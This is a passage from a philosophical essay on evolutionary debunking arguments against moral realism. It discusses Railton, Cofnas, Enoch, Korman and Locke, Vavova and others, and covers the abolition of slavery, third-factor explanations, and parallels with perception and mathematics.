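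He admits that nobody can establish the distortion hypothesis either. To show that evolved beliefs don't match the moral truths, you would need a list of them, and then you would have no reason to be a sceptic. But the sceptic needs only that distortion is possible and that we have no reason to think it less likely than indirect tracking.

Horn argues that we can rule out direct tracking because believing we ought to care for our offspring would have been just as useful if our real obligation had been to kill them. Sterelny and Fraser would reject this argument because its premise is false on their theory, which implies that parents ought to kill their children only if killing them would support stable cooperation. In a world where it did, caring for them might not have been useful.

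This reply works for someone who already accepts that moral facts are facts about cooperation. Someone who is undecided can still suppose that moral facts turn out to be something else, just as people who drank water could wonder what it was made of. So direct tracking also needs a linking premise. This premise is less obviously question-begging than a moral judgement like "pain is bad", because it is a claim about what moral facts are. But Sterelny and Fraser still have to support it with something other than our moral convictions.

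### Correction by unrest

The naturalist Peter Railton described a way in which moral facts could affect norms without anyone recognising them. In his 1986 article *Moral Realism*, he proposed, roughly, that the right arrangements are those that fully informed people would approve if they gave equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. When a society neglects some group's interests, this tends to happen:

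1. Members of the group are worse off than they would be under fairer arrangements, and they become discontented.
2. They resist, for example by working slowly, running away, rioting or organising.
3. Their resistance makes the existing norms expensive to maintain.
4. The society changes its norms to take more account of their interests.

The neglect itself produces pressure to change the old norms, even if nobody involved believes that they were unjust. Railton expects only an uneven long-run trend, and only towards including groups "capable of some degree of mobilization" (quoted in Cofnas 2020, *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*).

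A calculation with invented numbers shows why this qualification matters. Suppose a ruling class gains 100 a year by exploiting a group of labourers, and each revolt costs it 400. If the labourers revolt every ten years, revolts cost the rulers an average of 40 a year, and exploitation is still profitable. If they revolt every three years, the average rises to about 133, and exploitation is no longer profitable. How often they revolt depends on their weapons, their numbers and how easily they can meet, as well as on how badly the rulers treat them. Two groups can therefore suffer the same neglect while only one obtains better norms.

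Powerful people also resist when they lose privileges they should never have had. In 1861 the slaveholding states of the American South went to war to protect slavery. Railton's mechanism pushes norms towards the moral truth only if, over the long run, people whose interests are neglected resist more effectively than people whose privileges are threatened.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell object that societies often become concerned about groups that can't threaten anyone. For example, people in many countries care more about animal welfare than they used to, though animals can't organise a revolt. Something other than unrest must therefore change norms too, although unrest may still correct some of them.

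### What ended slavery?

Some realists believe that moral progress is evidence that moral beliefs track the truth. Michael Huemer argued in 2016 that societies have been converging for centuries on liberal values, by which he means moral equality, respect for individuals and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. This has happened on many separate issues, including slavery, torture and votes for women, and far too quickly for biological evolution to explain. Huemer thinks the best explanation is that people have gradually recognised that liberal values are correct.

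Cofnas offers a rival explanation, based on self-interest and empathy, that doesn't require anyone to have recognised a moral truth. According to the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, nomadic foragers don't allow any man to give orders to another. On this view, our ancestors overthrew their dominant males because they didn't like being bullied. Hierarchy returned with settled farming, and since then majorities have often resisted it when they could. Meanwhile, as societies became richer and safer, people became more sensitive to violence and readier to sympathise with others.

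Cofnas doubts that falling violence is good evidence of moral insight. The murder rate in the United States has fallen by about half since the 1990s, but nobody thinks Americans disapprove of murder much more now. People may also hate violence but be unable to stop it. He cites a warrior of the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people, who said that his side was tired of killing but couldn't trust its enemies.

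The abolition of slavery is a better test because it involved a change in what many people believed. Cofnas mentions Elizabeth Freeman, a slave in Massachusetts who heard a public reading of the state's new constitution in 1780. It declared that all men were born free and equal, so she sued for her freedom and won. Cofnas asks why the revolutionaries, who had demanded liberty for themselves, didn't extend it to slaves at once if they had discovered a moral truth about it. He concludes that both they and the slaves were pursuing their own interests. He attributes much of the white opposition to slavery to sympathy, which Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to arouse. Abolitionists also handed out drawings of the conditions on slave ships.

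A Railton-style naturalist can accept almost all of this. If the injustice of slavery consists partly in the neglect of slaves' interests, then Freeman's lawsuit was a case of injustice helping to bring about its own correction. Cofnas's explanation competes with Huemer's, on which people recognised the truth, but it describes much the same causes as Railton's. Historical evidence can't show whether those causes amount to injustice. It can show whether norms responded to neglected interests or to something else, such as power, and several kinds of evidence would help:

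- **Changes in power.** Slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose up in 1791, and France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794. Napoleon reversed this in 1802, although slaves had the same interests as before. To support tracking, historians would need to show that norms which neglect a group break down more often than norms which anger an equally powerful group for good reason.
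- **People with nothing to gain.** Hundreds of thousands of people in Britain signed petitions against the slave trade and slavery, and most had no personal stake in the matter. Self-interest doesn't easily explain this, so the question is whether arguments or sympathy moved them. If it was sympathy, support should have depended on how vivid and familiar the suffering seemed. If it was argument, people should also have changed their minds about similar wrongs that nobody had drawn for them.
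- **Independent convergence.** Britain used its navy and its treaties to press other countries to give up the slave trade. Countries that gave way to pressure, or copied their neighbours, don't count as separate discoveries of the same truth.

Opinion about foreigners provides a rough version of the second test. Cofnas reports that the United States spends less than 1 per cent of its federal budget on foreign aid, and that in a 2017 survey of likely voters 57 per cent thought this was too much and only 6 per cent too little. We would expect this if concern depended mainly on familiarity. Huemer could reply that people have recognised only part of the truth so far, but his theory predicts less each time he relies on this reply.

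Realists can also argue, as the philosopher Colin Marshall does, that empathy is a way of detecting wrongs. Someone who feels for a slave notices that the slave is suffering, which is a fact. Cofnas answers that kin selection and reciprocal altruism explain why we have empathy, and that realists must show why it should track moral truth. But this answer repeats the original debunking argument. If that argument fails, empathy may have been how people learned that slavery was wrong, so the history of abolition doesn't independently support the debunker. Cofnas himself concludes that convergence on liberal values, taken alone, favours neither realism nor antirealism.

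### Which cooperation counts?

The slave trade also depended on cooperation among merchants, insurers, sailors and planters on different continents, who had to trust one another's promises for years at a time. If moral truths are about what makes cooperation stable and profitable, a naturalist has to explain why they don't include the norms that made this trade possible.

Sterelny and Fraser can appeal to their requirement that a good package of norms distribute the gains appropriately. They say moral principles are stable because they are fair enough to give nearly everyone an incentive to cooperate. If this is only a claim about stability, the requirement rules out slavery only where slaves are numerous enough to make it unstable, as they were in Saint-Domingue. But slavery lasted for thousands of years in many places, and a society with few slaves can hold them down by force while nearly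 everyone else benefits. If "fair" instead means that slaves' interests count as much as their masters', the requirement rules out slavery everywhere, but only by relying on a moral belief that the debunker has challenged.

A naturalist could reply that forced labour isn't cooperation, because cooperation benefits everyone who takes part. This reply deals with slavery but not with conquest, because soldiers who invade a peaceful neighbour may share the risks and the plunder fairly among themselves, and their victims don't take part.

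Cultural group selection, the third of Sterelny and Fraser's routes to true norms, makes the difficulty worse. According to the anthropologists on whom Cofnas relies, hierarchical farming societies wiped out or absorbed more egalitarian foragers, and larger and better-organised states then did the same to smaller ones. Norms of discipline and conquest spread along with norms that kept the peace at home. Because group selection favoured both, Sterelny and Fraser would need some other reason to call the peaceful norms true and the others false.

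The theory of representation that Artiga uses does not provide one either. If the content of a moral belief depends on the conditions in which acting on it was beneficial, then "we ought to attack them" might represent the fact that the other group is weak and has full granaries. The belief would be true whenever raiding benefited the raiders. Most realists would regard that as a reason to reject this account of what moral beliefs represent.

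Railton avoids the problem by counting everyone's interests equally from the start. By that standard, slavery and conquest are both wrong, but Horn would ask how we know it is morally true that everyone's interests count equally. The confidence of people who accept equality doesn't answer this question, because evolution and culture made other people just as confident that outsiders matter less.

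A naturalist such as Copp could also argue that societies usually do better at peace with their neighbours. This gives some reason to favour peace without assuming that outsiders matter morally, and it may explain part of the historical trend towards peace. But the argument depends on what the outsiders can offer or threaten. It supports honesty and fair dealing between people who need one another, but is a much weaker objection to enslaving a small group that is too weak to resist and has little to trade.

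## Can a third factor explain the match between moral belief and moral truth?

Some realists try to explain the match between moral beliefs and moral truths by finding what philosophers call a third factor, something that shaped people's moral beliefs and also makes certain moral claims true. The beliefs and truths would then agree although neither explains the other. Similarly, a falling barometer often comes before a storm because low air pressure causes both. If there is such a factor, a realist can accept Street's adaptive link account in full and still deny that our moral beliefs are true by luck.

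Non-naturalists have the most to gain from a third-factor account. They usually hold that moral facts cause nothing, so they can't say that selection or social learning favoured moral beliefs because they were true. The best-known accounts of this kind come from David Enoch, Erik Wielenberg and Knut Skarsaune.

### Survival, rights and pleasure

Enoch starts from the claim that survival is at least somewhat good. Applied to feeding one's children, his account goes like this:

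1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. So an act that promotes survival is at least somewhat good for that reason.
3. Feeding children promotes their survival, so feeding them is at least somewhat good.
4. Selection favoured beliefs that led our ancestors to keep their children alive, including the belief that feeding them is good.
5. So selection favoured a belief that is true.

The first step is a *bridging claim*, which connects the factor that shaped our beliefs with the moral truth. Enoch calls the resulting match a pre-established harmony, after Leibniz's idea that God made mind and body agree without either affecting the other.

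Wielenberg's example is the belief that we have rights. Only a creature that can reason and reflect can hold this belief, and Wielenberg claims that all such creatures have rights. If so, nobody can believe falsely that she has rights. Skarsaune starts from pleasure and pain. Selection led our ancestors to enjoy what helped them reproduce and to suffer from what didn't, and people tend to judge what they enjoy good and what makes them suffer bad. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, many of these judgements are true.

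| Philosopher | What shapes our beliefs | Bridging claim |
|---|---|---|
| Enoch | Selection for beliefs that promote survival | Survival is at least somewhat good |
| Wielenberg | The ability to reason and reflect | Creatures with this ability have rights |
| Skarsaune | Pleasure and pain | Pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad |

These accounts greatly reduce the luck a realist needs. Someone who guesses the answers to ten independent moral questions is very unlikely to get them all right. But if all ten answers follow from one bridging claim, and she picks that claim at random from three candidates, she has a one in three chance of getting them all right.

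Bhogal objects that two things can share a cause and still match by coincidence. He imagines a boy who throws two balls that collide in the air and fly off towards two balconies, where each hits the high A on a piano. The collision explains both notes, but it is still a coincidence that they are the same. In another example, a friend tells you she intends to go to a concert tomorrow. The next evening, her intention explains both why she is there and why you believe she is, and it is no coincidence that your belief matches the fact. Bhogal thinks third factors are like the collision, since they explain the beliefs and the truths but not why the two match.

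Enoch's account seems closer to the concert case than the piano case. If your friend had planned to see a film instead, you would have believed that she was at the cinema, and she would have been there. Similarly, if children had needed a different diet, selection would have favoured giving them that diet, and if survival is good, giving it to them would have been good. In the piano case, by contrast, a slightly different collision would probably have produced two different notes. But this defence assumes that survival is good and does not explain why we are right about that.

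Each account also covers only some of our moral beliefs. Suppose a mother has enough food to save either her own child or three unrelated children. If every child's survival is equally good, saving the three does more good, but kin selection favours a mother who saves her own. Enoch can explain why we are right that feeding one's own child is somewhat good. He has not yet shown whether we are right that we owe our own children more than strangers, a judgement Street asked about. Wielenberg's account has a similar limit, because the ability to reason that lets a slave believe he has a right to freedom also lets his owner believe he has a right to own people.

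Other factors could fill some of these gaps. In *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, Korman and Locke (2020) mention several philosophers, including Kevin Brosnan and William Talbott, who appeal to the value of cooperation to cover duties to people outside the family.

### How a naturalist can use a third factor

Some naturalists identify the supposed third factor with the moral fact itself. If a parent's duty consists in facts about what children need, then an account on which those facts explain our belief in the duty is a tracking account, and no third factor is necessary.

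Other naturalists hold that moral truth depends on natural facts that did not produce our beliefs. On Copp's conditional explanation, for example, norms spread because they helped people cooperate, and if his theory is true, this is also roughly what makes them correct. Bhogal counts Copp as a third-factor theorist, while Korman and Locke count him among those who reduce moral facts to the natural facts in the evolutionary explanation. The difference matters because Korman and Locke's main objection applies only to accounts on which moral facts neither explain our moral beliefs nor result from them.

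A naturalist's bridging claim also differs from Enoch's, which is a judgement about what is good. A naturalist can offer a claim about what goodness consists in and try to support it with evidence other than moral conviction. Finding such evidence raises the same difficulties that Copp and the defenders of tracking already face.

### Street's argument about pain

Skarsaune's bridging claim may look the safest of the three, since hardly anyone doubts that pain is bad, but Street had already replied to realists who appeal to pain. She considers only the claim that a person's pain gives *that person* a reason to stop it, which is the easiest case for realists. She thinks that if they can't defend this claim, they can't defend the claim that the pain gives other people a reason to stop it either.

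Street's argument depends on whether a creature has to dislike a sensation for that sensation to be a pain, and she suggests that it does. On her proposal, a pain is a sensation that the creature unreflectively takes to count in favour of whatever would avoid, lessen or stop it. She compares this with the expression "Juliet's beloved", which refers to Romeo alone, although he is her beloved only because she loves him. Similarly, a burning feeling is a pain partly because the person who has it dislikes it. Street doesn't claim that every sensation people dislike is a pain, since people also dislike the smell of rotten eggs.

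A realist might reject this proposal and say that a creature could like its pains. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they have the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation. He still has good reason to let the leg heal, because he needs to walk, but it is hard to believe that the sensation itself gives him a reason to get rid of it. If the realist insists that it does, Street asks why nearly all of us dislike such sensations. The obvious answer is that animals that enjoyed the sensation of a broken bone left few descendants. We can give this explanation without saying whether the sensation is bad, so the Darwinian dilemma applies again.

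This half of the argument succeeds, but few realists need to dispute it. When they say that pain is bad, they usually mean that suffering is bad, and the patient isn't suffering.

If the realist instead accepts Street's proposal, pain is bad only because the creature that feels it dislikes it. Dislike is an evaluative attitude, so Street concludes that the badness of pain depends on our evaluative attitudes and that realists are wrong about pain.

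This half is weaker. Realists already accept that some moral truths about a person depend on that person's attitudes, as Hitler's depravity depended on what he valued. A prisoner might hate the feeling of the whip but believe, like his guards, that he deserves it and has no reason to want it to stop. Even if no amount of reflection on his other values would change his mind, a realist can say that he is mistaken, and that his suffering gives him a reason to escape it whatever he or anyone else thinks. This is a realist claim, even though it is about a sensation he dislikes. Street leaves room for it, since she allows that pain may be bad independently of our *other* evaluative attitudes.

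So Street shows that pain is bad partly because of the sufferer's attitude towards it, but she does not show that attitudes determine whether suffering matters. Skarsaune can restate his bridging claim as "it is usually bad for a creature to have a sensation it dislikes". He must then explain how we know this, just as Enoch must explain how we know that survival is good.

### Relying on a disputed moral belief

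Enoch's bridging claim is itself a moral belief that selection would have encouraged whether or not it was true. Critics therefore accuse third-factor theorists of begging the question. Horn raised a similar objection to accounts like Copp's.

Korman and Locke reject third-factor accounts, but they don't think this accusation succeeds. They consider three things that critics might mean by it:

- **Using a claim that the opponent disputes.** If nobody could do this, then meeting one person who doubted everything would leave you with no justified beliefs.
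- **Trusting a source without independent evidence that it is reliable.** If such evidence were always necessary, you would need a second source to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on without end.
- **Reasoning from some beliefs to the conclusion that those same beliefs are reliable.** Everyone who defends perception does this too.

Korman and Locke conclude that we may trust some sources by default, including perception, memory and perhaps our moral sense, until we find a reason not to. Katia Vavova has similarly argued that debunkers can't demand wholly independent support for morality without undermining all our other beliefs.

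The comparison with perception is only partly convincing, because we can use perception to discover its own flaws. People have used their eyes to discover that each eye has a blind spot, and to check with a ruler that two lines that look unequal are the same length. The eyes could have done much worse in such tests, so the fact that they generally do well is some evidence that they are reliable.

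It is harder to see how a third-factor account could fail such a test. Raiders could copy Enoch's argument by taking "dominating others is good" as their bridging claim, just as defenders of a conquest-centred theory could copy Copp's. We think that claim is false, but the raiders would think the same of any claim that gives outsiders' survival equal weight.

Korman and Locke mention an even easier way to pass the test. You use your moral intuitions to judge whether it is good to feed your children, and conclude that it is. You then check whether you believe this, and find that you do. After doing the same for all your other moral beliefs, you conclude that you have been miraculously lucky to have true moral beliefs. Enoch's argument is better because it offers an explanation of the match. But someone whose moral beliefs were badly wrong could use either method to conclude that their beliefs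 were true.

A defender of third factors can answer that perception has the same problem, since a person whose whole life was a consistent dream would also find that her senses passed every test. That is true, but Joyce's contrast between boulders and morality still applies. Enoch explains why we value survival without assuming that the *goodness* of survival affected anyone. Korman and Locke base their objection on this difference.

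### Korman and Locke's explanatory constraint

Korman and Locke call a reply to debunkers "minimalist" if it concedes that moral facts neither explain our moral beliefs nor result from them. Minimalists argue, as Clarke-Doane does, that our beliefs are nevertheless safe, sensitive or otherwise reliable. Their arguments rely on moral beliefs, such as Enoch's belief that survival is good.

Korman and Locke answer that the concession undermines the belief directly. Minimalists assume that it could undermine the belief only by showing that the belief is unsafe or has some similar fault, so they try to prove it has no such fault. But if the concession is enough to undermine moral beliefs, minimalists are no longer entitled to the moral beliefs they use in the proof, including the belief that survival is good.

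To support this, Korman and Locke describe Jack, who sees a streak in a cloud chamber and believes that a proton caused it because some Martians told him that protons cause such streaks. He then learns that the Martians know no physics and said "proton" only because they like how the word sounds. A law of Martian psychology makes them like it, so they could not easily have told him anything else. The laws of nature also ensure that protons do cause such streaks. Jack's belief is therefore safe, and he can work this out as long as he keeps relying on what the Martians told him. He should clearly give up the belief anyway. The best explanation seems to be that he has learned that the facts about streaks had nothing to do with why he holds it.

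Korman and Locke first consider a simple rule that turns out to be too strict. Under this rule, if a person believes that the fact that *p* neither explains nor is explained by her belief that *p*, she is rationally committed to withholding that belief. But suppose you see a fire in the fireplace and conclude that smoke is coming out of the chimney. Your belief is reasonable, even though neither the smoke nor the belief caused the other.

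They therefore replace the single fact with a *domain*, or subject matter. On the revised rule, a person must withhold her belief that *p* if she thinks it has no explanatory connection in either direction with facts in the domain that *p* is about. You may keep your belief about the chimney because you have seen smoke come out of chimneys before, and those earlier facts help explain your belief. Minimalists can't defend their moral beliefs this way, because they concede that no moral facts help explain those beliefs.

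A third-factor theorist would prefer a different revision, on which a belief is also acceptable if a single fact explains both the belief and its truth. This version gives the right result in the fireplace case, because the fire explains both the smoke and your belief that there is smoke. It would also permit the belief that feeding children is good, because the fact that feeding keeps them alive helps explain both why we believe this and why it is true.

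Korman and Locke reject this version with a second story about Jack. He learns from a reliable source that someone has fired a proton through a cloud chamber. Without looking, he infers from what the Martians told him that the chamber contains a streak. The proton is a third factor, because it explains both the streak and his belief in it. But Jack still shouldn't believe there is a streak, because he has no good reason to believe that protons leave streaks.

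This is a serious problem for Enoch. Jack's belief about protons plays the same role as the claim that survival is good. In each case a common factor connects belief and truth, but the person can recognise the connection only by relying on a bridging claim whose origin gives no reason to trust it.

Enoch can reply that the Martians' word was Jack's only ground for his bridging claim, whereas survival seems good to us when we think about it. Korman and Locke allow for this by changing the story so that someone brainwashes Jack into finding it obvious that protons cause streaks, which leaves him no better off.

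### Moral occasionalism

Killoren (2021), in *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke*, objects to the revised rule by asking what a domain is. The same fact can belong to many domains, so the rule can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, a person must give up a belief if it belongs to even one domain in which nothing has an explanatory connection with it. This is much too strict, because it would require scientists to give up their belief that the sun will burn out in about five billion years. That belief belongs to the domain of the distant future, which futurologists study, and no facts about the distant future explain what scientists believe today.

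On the wide reading, she need not give up the belief if there is such a connection in at least one of the domains it belongs to. The sun's fate is also a matter of physics, and physical facts do explain the scientists' belief. Killoren argues that a non-naturalist can satisfy this version of the rule by accepting what he calls *moral occasionalism*.

The name comes from philosophers such as Malebranche, who thought that minds and bodies don't affect each other and that God makes events in the two correspond. In Killoren's version, ordinary natural facts take God's place. In Harman's case of the burning cat, the cat's pain both makes the act wrong and leads the observer to believe that it is wrong. The wrongness itself doesn't cause the belief. Killoren thinks that the cat's pain and the wrongness of hurting it belong to one domain, because people who study ethics study both what is wrong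 and what makes it wrong. If so, a fact from that domain explains the observer's belief.

Enoch explains moral beliefs by our species' distant history, while Killoren explains them by what is in front of the observer. We can explain good eyesight in the same two ways, by how the eye evolved or by how it works. Enoch's and Killoren's explanations are compatible, but Killoren thinks only his own meets the domain rule, because facts about evolution and facts about morality don't together form a single natural subject matter.

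His account may be hard to combine with non-naturalism. If the cat's pain fully explains the wrongness of the act, the wrongness looks like another natural fact. Killoren suggests that the pain might explain it only in part, or only in a special normative sense. But then something else must connect the pain to the wrongness, presumably a moral principle that causing needless pain is wrong, and the cat's pain doesn't explain why that principle is true.

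The wide reading is also too lenient. Facts about protons and facts about streaks both belong to physics, so a physical fact explains Jack's belief that there is a streak in the chamber, and the rule lets him keep it. Since Jack passes this test, passing it shouldn't reassure a non-naturalist. Killoren says that he has given no positive reason to believe moral occasionalism, and that it might be open to its own debunking argument.

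### From domains to supporting facts

Korman and Locke have since given up the domain rule. *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat* (Korman and Locke 2021) describes Nysha, who reads in a book that there are monarch butterflies in Namibia and then learns that the author made everything up. She should stop believing it. But the book mentions Namibia only because the country exists, so a fact about Namibia helps explain her belief, and the wide reading would let her keep it. Korman and Locke also agree with Killoren that the narrow reading rules out reasonable beliefs.

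Their new proposal is, roughly, that a belief loses its justification if the person isn't entitled to think that the facts she treats as reasons support it, given everything else she ought to believe. Past sunrises support the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. But the fact that a book mentions butterflies in Namibia doesn't support Nysha's belief once she knows that the author invented them.

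The condition about what she *treats* as a reason is important. Suppose Sonya sees a switch in the "on" position and concludes that the lights in her room are on. She then learns that the switch controls a different room. The lights in her room are in fact on, and she could see the switch only because of them. The fact that they are on therefore helps explain her belief and supports it. But she treated the switch's position as her reason, and that doesn't support her belief.

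Bhogal points out that this new proposal may not rule out third factors. A father might treat the fact that food will keep his son alive as a reason to believe he should feed his son. It isn't clear that he must stop treating this fact as support for his belief when he learns about evolution.

Korman and Locke's treatment of Jack suggests an answer. They say that "a proton went through the chamber" supports "there is a streak in the chamber" only together with the claim that protons leave streaks. Similarly, "food will keep my son alive" supports "I should feed him" only together with a claim such as "his survival is good". Whether the father may keep his belief then depends on whether he may keep that claim. The new rule better explains why Nysha and Sonya are wrong, but it doesn't settle the dispute about morality, which the old rule would have done.

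### Who has to defend the bridging claim?

Third factors are least helpful with the most basic moral principles. If survival is good, the fact that feeding our children helps them survive can explain both why we believe we should feed them and why that belief is true. To explain in the same way why we are right that survival is good, we would need another fact that explains both the belief and its truth. Evolution can explain the belief, but non-naturalists usually think that nothing explains the most basic moral principles. If they are right, no third factor can explain both such a principle and our belief in it.

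Defenders of third-factor explanations could answer that survival is good because it makes other good things possible, such as friendship. But then they rely on the principle that friendship is good, and a debunker can ask the same question about that principle. Eventually they reach a principle that has no third factor, and all their explanations depend on it.

A non-naturalist can object that this demand is unreasonable, because it also threatens beliefs about logic and mathematics. Numbers don't seem to cause our beliefs about them, and it is hard to find a further fact that would explain both why basic arithmetic is true and why we believe it. Korman and Locke accept that their objection extends to some well-known defences of mathematical knowledge. Anyone more confident in arithmetic than in their constraint has a reason to doubt the constraint, or at least to want a version that doesn't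 threaten belief in arithmetic.

The burden of proof starts with the debunker. If we may trust our moral sense by default, she has to show that moral truth had no part in producing our beliefs, and the evidence that it had none is much better for beliefs about parental love than for the condemnation of slavery. But third-factor theorists concede that moral facts explain none of our moral beliefs, so the burden passes to them. They have to explain why we should still trust the bridging claim when it would have seemed just as obvious if it were false. Calling it a necessary truth doesn't help, because people can believe necessary truths for bad reasons.

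Korman and Locke think a realist can avoid this burden only by withdrawing the concession. She could say that God ensured that evolution would give us reliable moral faculties, that we grasp moral truths directly by reason, or that moral facts are among the natural facts that shaped our beliefs. Naturalists choose the last option, but they must then show that they have identified the right natural facts. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Moral Relativism*, Korman and Locke warn that such identifications tend to have very counterintuitive implications about what is right and wrong. A naturalist can dismiss some of the intuitions that her theory contradicts as products of evolution, but then she can't treat the intuitions that agree with it as strong evidence in its favour.

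## Does the argument prove too much, and does antirealism escape it?

Critics of third-factor accounts object that a realist can't assume survival is good once a debunker has cast doubt on all her moral beliefs. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova applies the same rule to the debunker. To show that evolution led us away from the moral truth, the debunker seems to need some idea of what the moral truth is.

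### A dilemma for the debunker

Vavova thinks debunkers switch between two principles. Under the first, you can't rationally keep a belief unless you have good reason to think it is true. Under the second, you can keep a belief until you have good reason to think it is mistaken, and then you have to give it up.

Street sometimes relies on the stricter principle. She compares evolution to a careless hypnotist. If a hypnotist makes you believe that Hayes was the twentieth president, you have no good reason to think this is true, though you might have had one if you had learned it at school. When Derek Parfit answers that pain is plainly bad, whatever made us believe it, Street replies that a good reason must be independent of the beliefs in doubt. But if every belief needs independent support, we also have to stop trusting perception, because you can check your eyes against your ears but can't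 check all your senses without using any of them. The argument would then no longer depend on evolution, and we would lose our evidence for evolution too.

Vavova concludes that the debunker should use the more lenient principle and produce evidence of error. In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Evolution influenced our moral beliefs, and it favours adaptive beliefs, not true ones.
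2. The adaptive moral beliefs and the true moral beliefs come apart.
3. So a process that is a bad guide to moral truth influenced our moral beliefs.
4. So our moral beliefs are likely to be mistaken.

The second step is necessary because selection also favoured adaptive beliefs about cliffs and tigers, and those beliefs were mostly true. The step also seems correct. Having as many children as possible might spread your genes, but hardly anyone thinks we have a duty to do so. Suspicion of people who look different may have been adaptive, yet racial discrimination is wrong.

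These are moral beliefs, however, so the debunker faces a dilemma. If we may use moral beliefs, we can identify where the adaptive beliefs differ from the true ones, but also where they match. For example, pain is bad and survival is good, and evolution led us to believe both. We can use these beliefs to correct the others. If we may not use any moral beliefs, we have no grounds for the second step. Street says that, conceptually, the moral truth could be anything, but then it could be exactly what selection favoured.

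Vavova claims to have shown only that evolution gives us no reason to think our moral beliefs are mistaken, not that those beliefs are true. Even so, she seems to ask too much of the debunker, who needs only an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt the basis for a belief rather than a reason to think it false. Learning that you had taken Joyce's pill, which causes a belief about who won at Waterloo, would give you such a defeater even if you had no independent idea who won.

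Vavova answers that in such cases we do know something about the subject. Suppose you form a belief about who the nineteenth president was by drawing one of 45 names from a hat. You have about a 2 per cent chance of being right, but you can work this out only because you know that presidential history doesn't affect which name you draw. Similarly, the debunker would have to know that nothing connects evolution with the moral truth.

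### Can you be a bad judge of something you know nothing about?

Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, defends the debunker by arguing that you can know nothing about a subject and still learn that you judge it badly. A girl called Madeleine hears the phrase "morphic resonance field" on television and asks her father whether she can reliably tell when one is present. He says no. She now has good reason to distrust her judgements about these fields, though she has no idea what they are.

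Her father may know what they are, so Koon adds cases in which nobody has any knowledge of the subject. In one, we discover that aliens implanted all our moral instincts at birth to make us obedient slaves and consumers. We should then stop trusting those instincts. Someone might object that we are assuming obedience to aliens isn't the highest good, since if it were, the aliens would have made us more reliable. Koon replies that we can instead suspend judgement about what morality requires, leaving open the possibility that obedience is the highest good without giving it much more weight than any other possibility.

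This reply depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose there are a hundred possible moral codes and evolution led us to one of them. If we give each code equal weight, we have a 1 per cent chance of having the right one. But if we ask only whether moral truth is about cooperation or about something else, and weight those two answers equally, the chance that evolution led us to roughly the right answer is 50 per cent. In the hat example, each slip of paper counts as one possibility, but nobody has shown how to count possible moral truths. So we can't conclude from ignorance alone that we are probably wrong.

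The debunker may not need to establish this. In the case of the aliens, we should suspend judgement even if we can't calculate how likely we are to be right, because we have learned something specific about where our moral beliefs came from. Ordinary perception is different because we have no evidence that aliens produce it. Vavova's dilemma therefore works against a debunker who claims to have proved that our moral beliefs are mostly false, but not clearly against one who claims that their origin removes our grounds for them.

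The debunker still has to show that evolution is relevantly like the aliens. Koon thinks it is, partly because selection favoured our moral instincts because they helped us cooperate, and partly because small accidents could have changed them. Chimpanzees and bonobos share 99.6 per cent of their genes, but chimpanzees are violent and male-dominated, while bonobos are more peaceful and dominated by coalitions of females. The primatologist Richard Wrangham traces the difference to gorillas, which competed with chimpanzees for food north of the Congo River but did not live to the south, where bonobos evolved. Koon compares the evolution of morality to roulette, in which a tiny change to the spin can change the result.

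The comparison, like the hive-bee example, works less well for parental care. Mothers in both species nurse and carry their young for years, so accidents of this kind threaten our attitudes to rank and aggression more than our attitudes to parental care.

### Seeing chairs

Street denies that her argument extends to perception, because she thinks some circular defences are better than others. Suppose you see six chairs, a laptop and a table. You note that evolution gave you the ability to see them, and conclude that this ability is reliable because they are really there. Berker contrasts this worthless defence with one that Street accepts. People can trip over medium-sized objects, eat them or be eaten by them, so creatures that detected such objects accurately tended to leave more descendants. This defence still relies on the senses, but it explains why accuracy was useful. Street thinks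 Parfit's reply about pain is like the first defence, because it repeats that the belief is true without explaining why evolution would have led us to a true belief.

Berker thinks both defences fail. Suppose we find a book of unknown origin about a forgotten period of history. Halfway through, we read that people carefully checked books of this kind and destroyed the inaccurate ones. This passage gives us no reason to trust the book. Similarly, if we seriously doubt our senses, we can't restore our trust in them with a story about evolution that we learned by using them.

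That is right about someone who doubts perception altogether, and perception and morality are alike in this respect. But most of us start out trusting both, and then ask what we learn from science. If Joyce's contrast between boulders and morality holds, biology may give us reason to stop trusting our moral sense without giving us any reason to stop trusting our eyes.

### Counting lions

Many debunkers also contrast morality with mathematics. Joyce imagines that three lions are chasing you, two give up, and you conclude that it is safe to slow down. He thinks false beliefs about arithmetic would obviously have been harmful, so we can't explain why ours were useful without assuming they are true.

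Justin Clarke-Doane argued in 2012 that this contrast fails. Suppose exactly one lion is behind each of two bushes. Anyone who sees one lion leave and thinks none remain is in danger because there is another lion. We can state the relevant facts about lions without mentioning numbers, by saying that there is a lion behind each bush, that they are different lions, and that there are no others. This would still be true if numbers did not exist, or if, inconceivably, one and one made zero. So selection would have favoured the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 whatever the truth about numbers, just as it would have favoured a sense of parental duty whatever the truth about duties.

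If Clarke-Doane is right, someone who rejects moral realism because of evolution should reject realism about mathematics for the same reason. This counts against the debunker if we are surer of mathematics than of her argument.

The parallel isn't complete. Someone who stops believing in numbers can go on counting and keep all the truths about lions that made arithmetic useful. But a person who stopped believing in duties would still know that children die without care, and couldn't tell from that alone whether she ought to feed them. We also know of societies with incompatible moral codes but none with incompatible elementary arithmetic, so the worry that we could easily have believed otherwise is stronger in the moral case. Neither difference explains how we could know about numbers that cause nothing. A realist about both subjects still has to explain this, as Vavova points out, but philosophers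 were asking for an explanation long before anyone appealed to evolution.

### Reasons to believe

The debunker can't easily do without judgements about what we have reason to believe, because her own argument relies on them. In Vavova's example, if every tiger you have met ate meat, you have reason to believe that the next one will. According to Street, we tend to think this way because it gave our ancestors true beliefs about tigers, which were useful whether or not there are independent truths about what counts as a reason.

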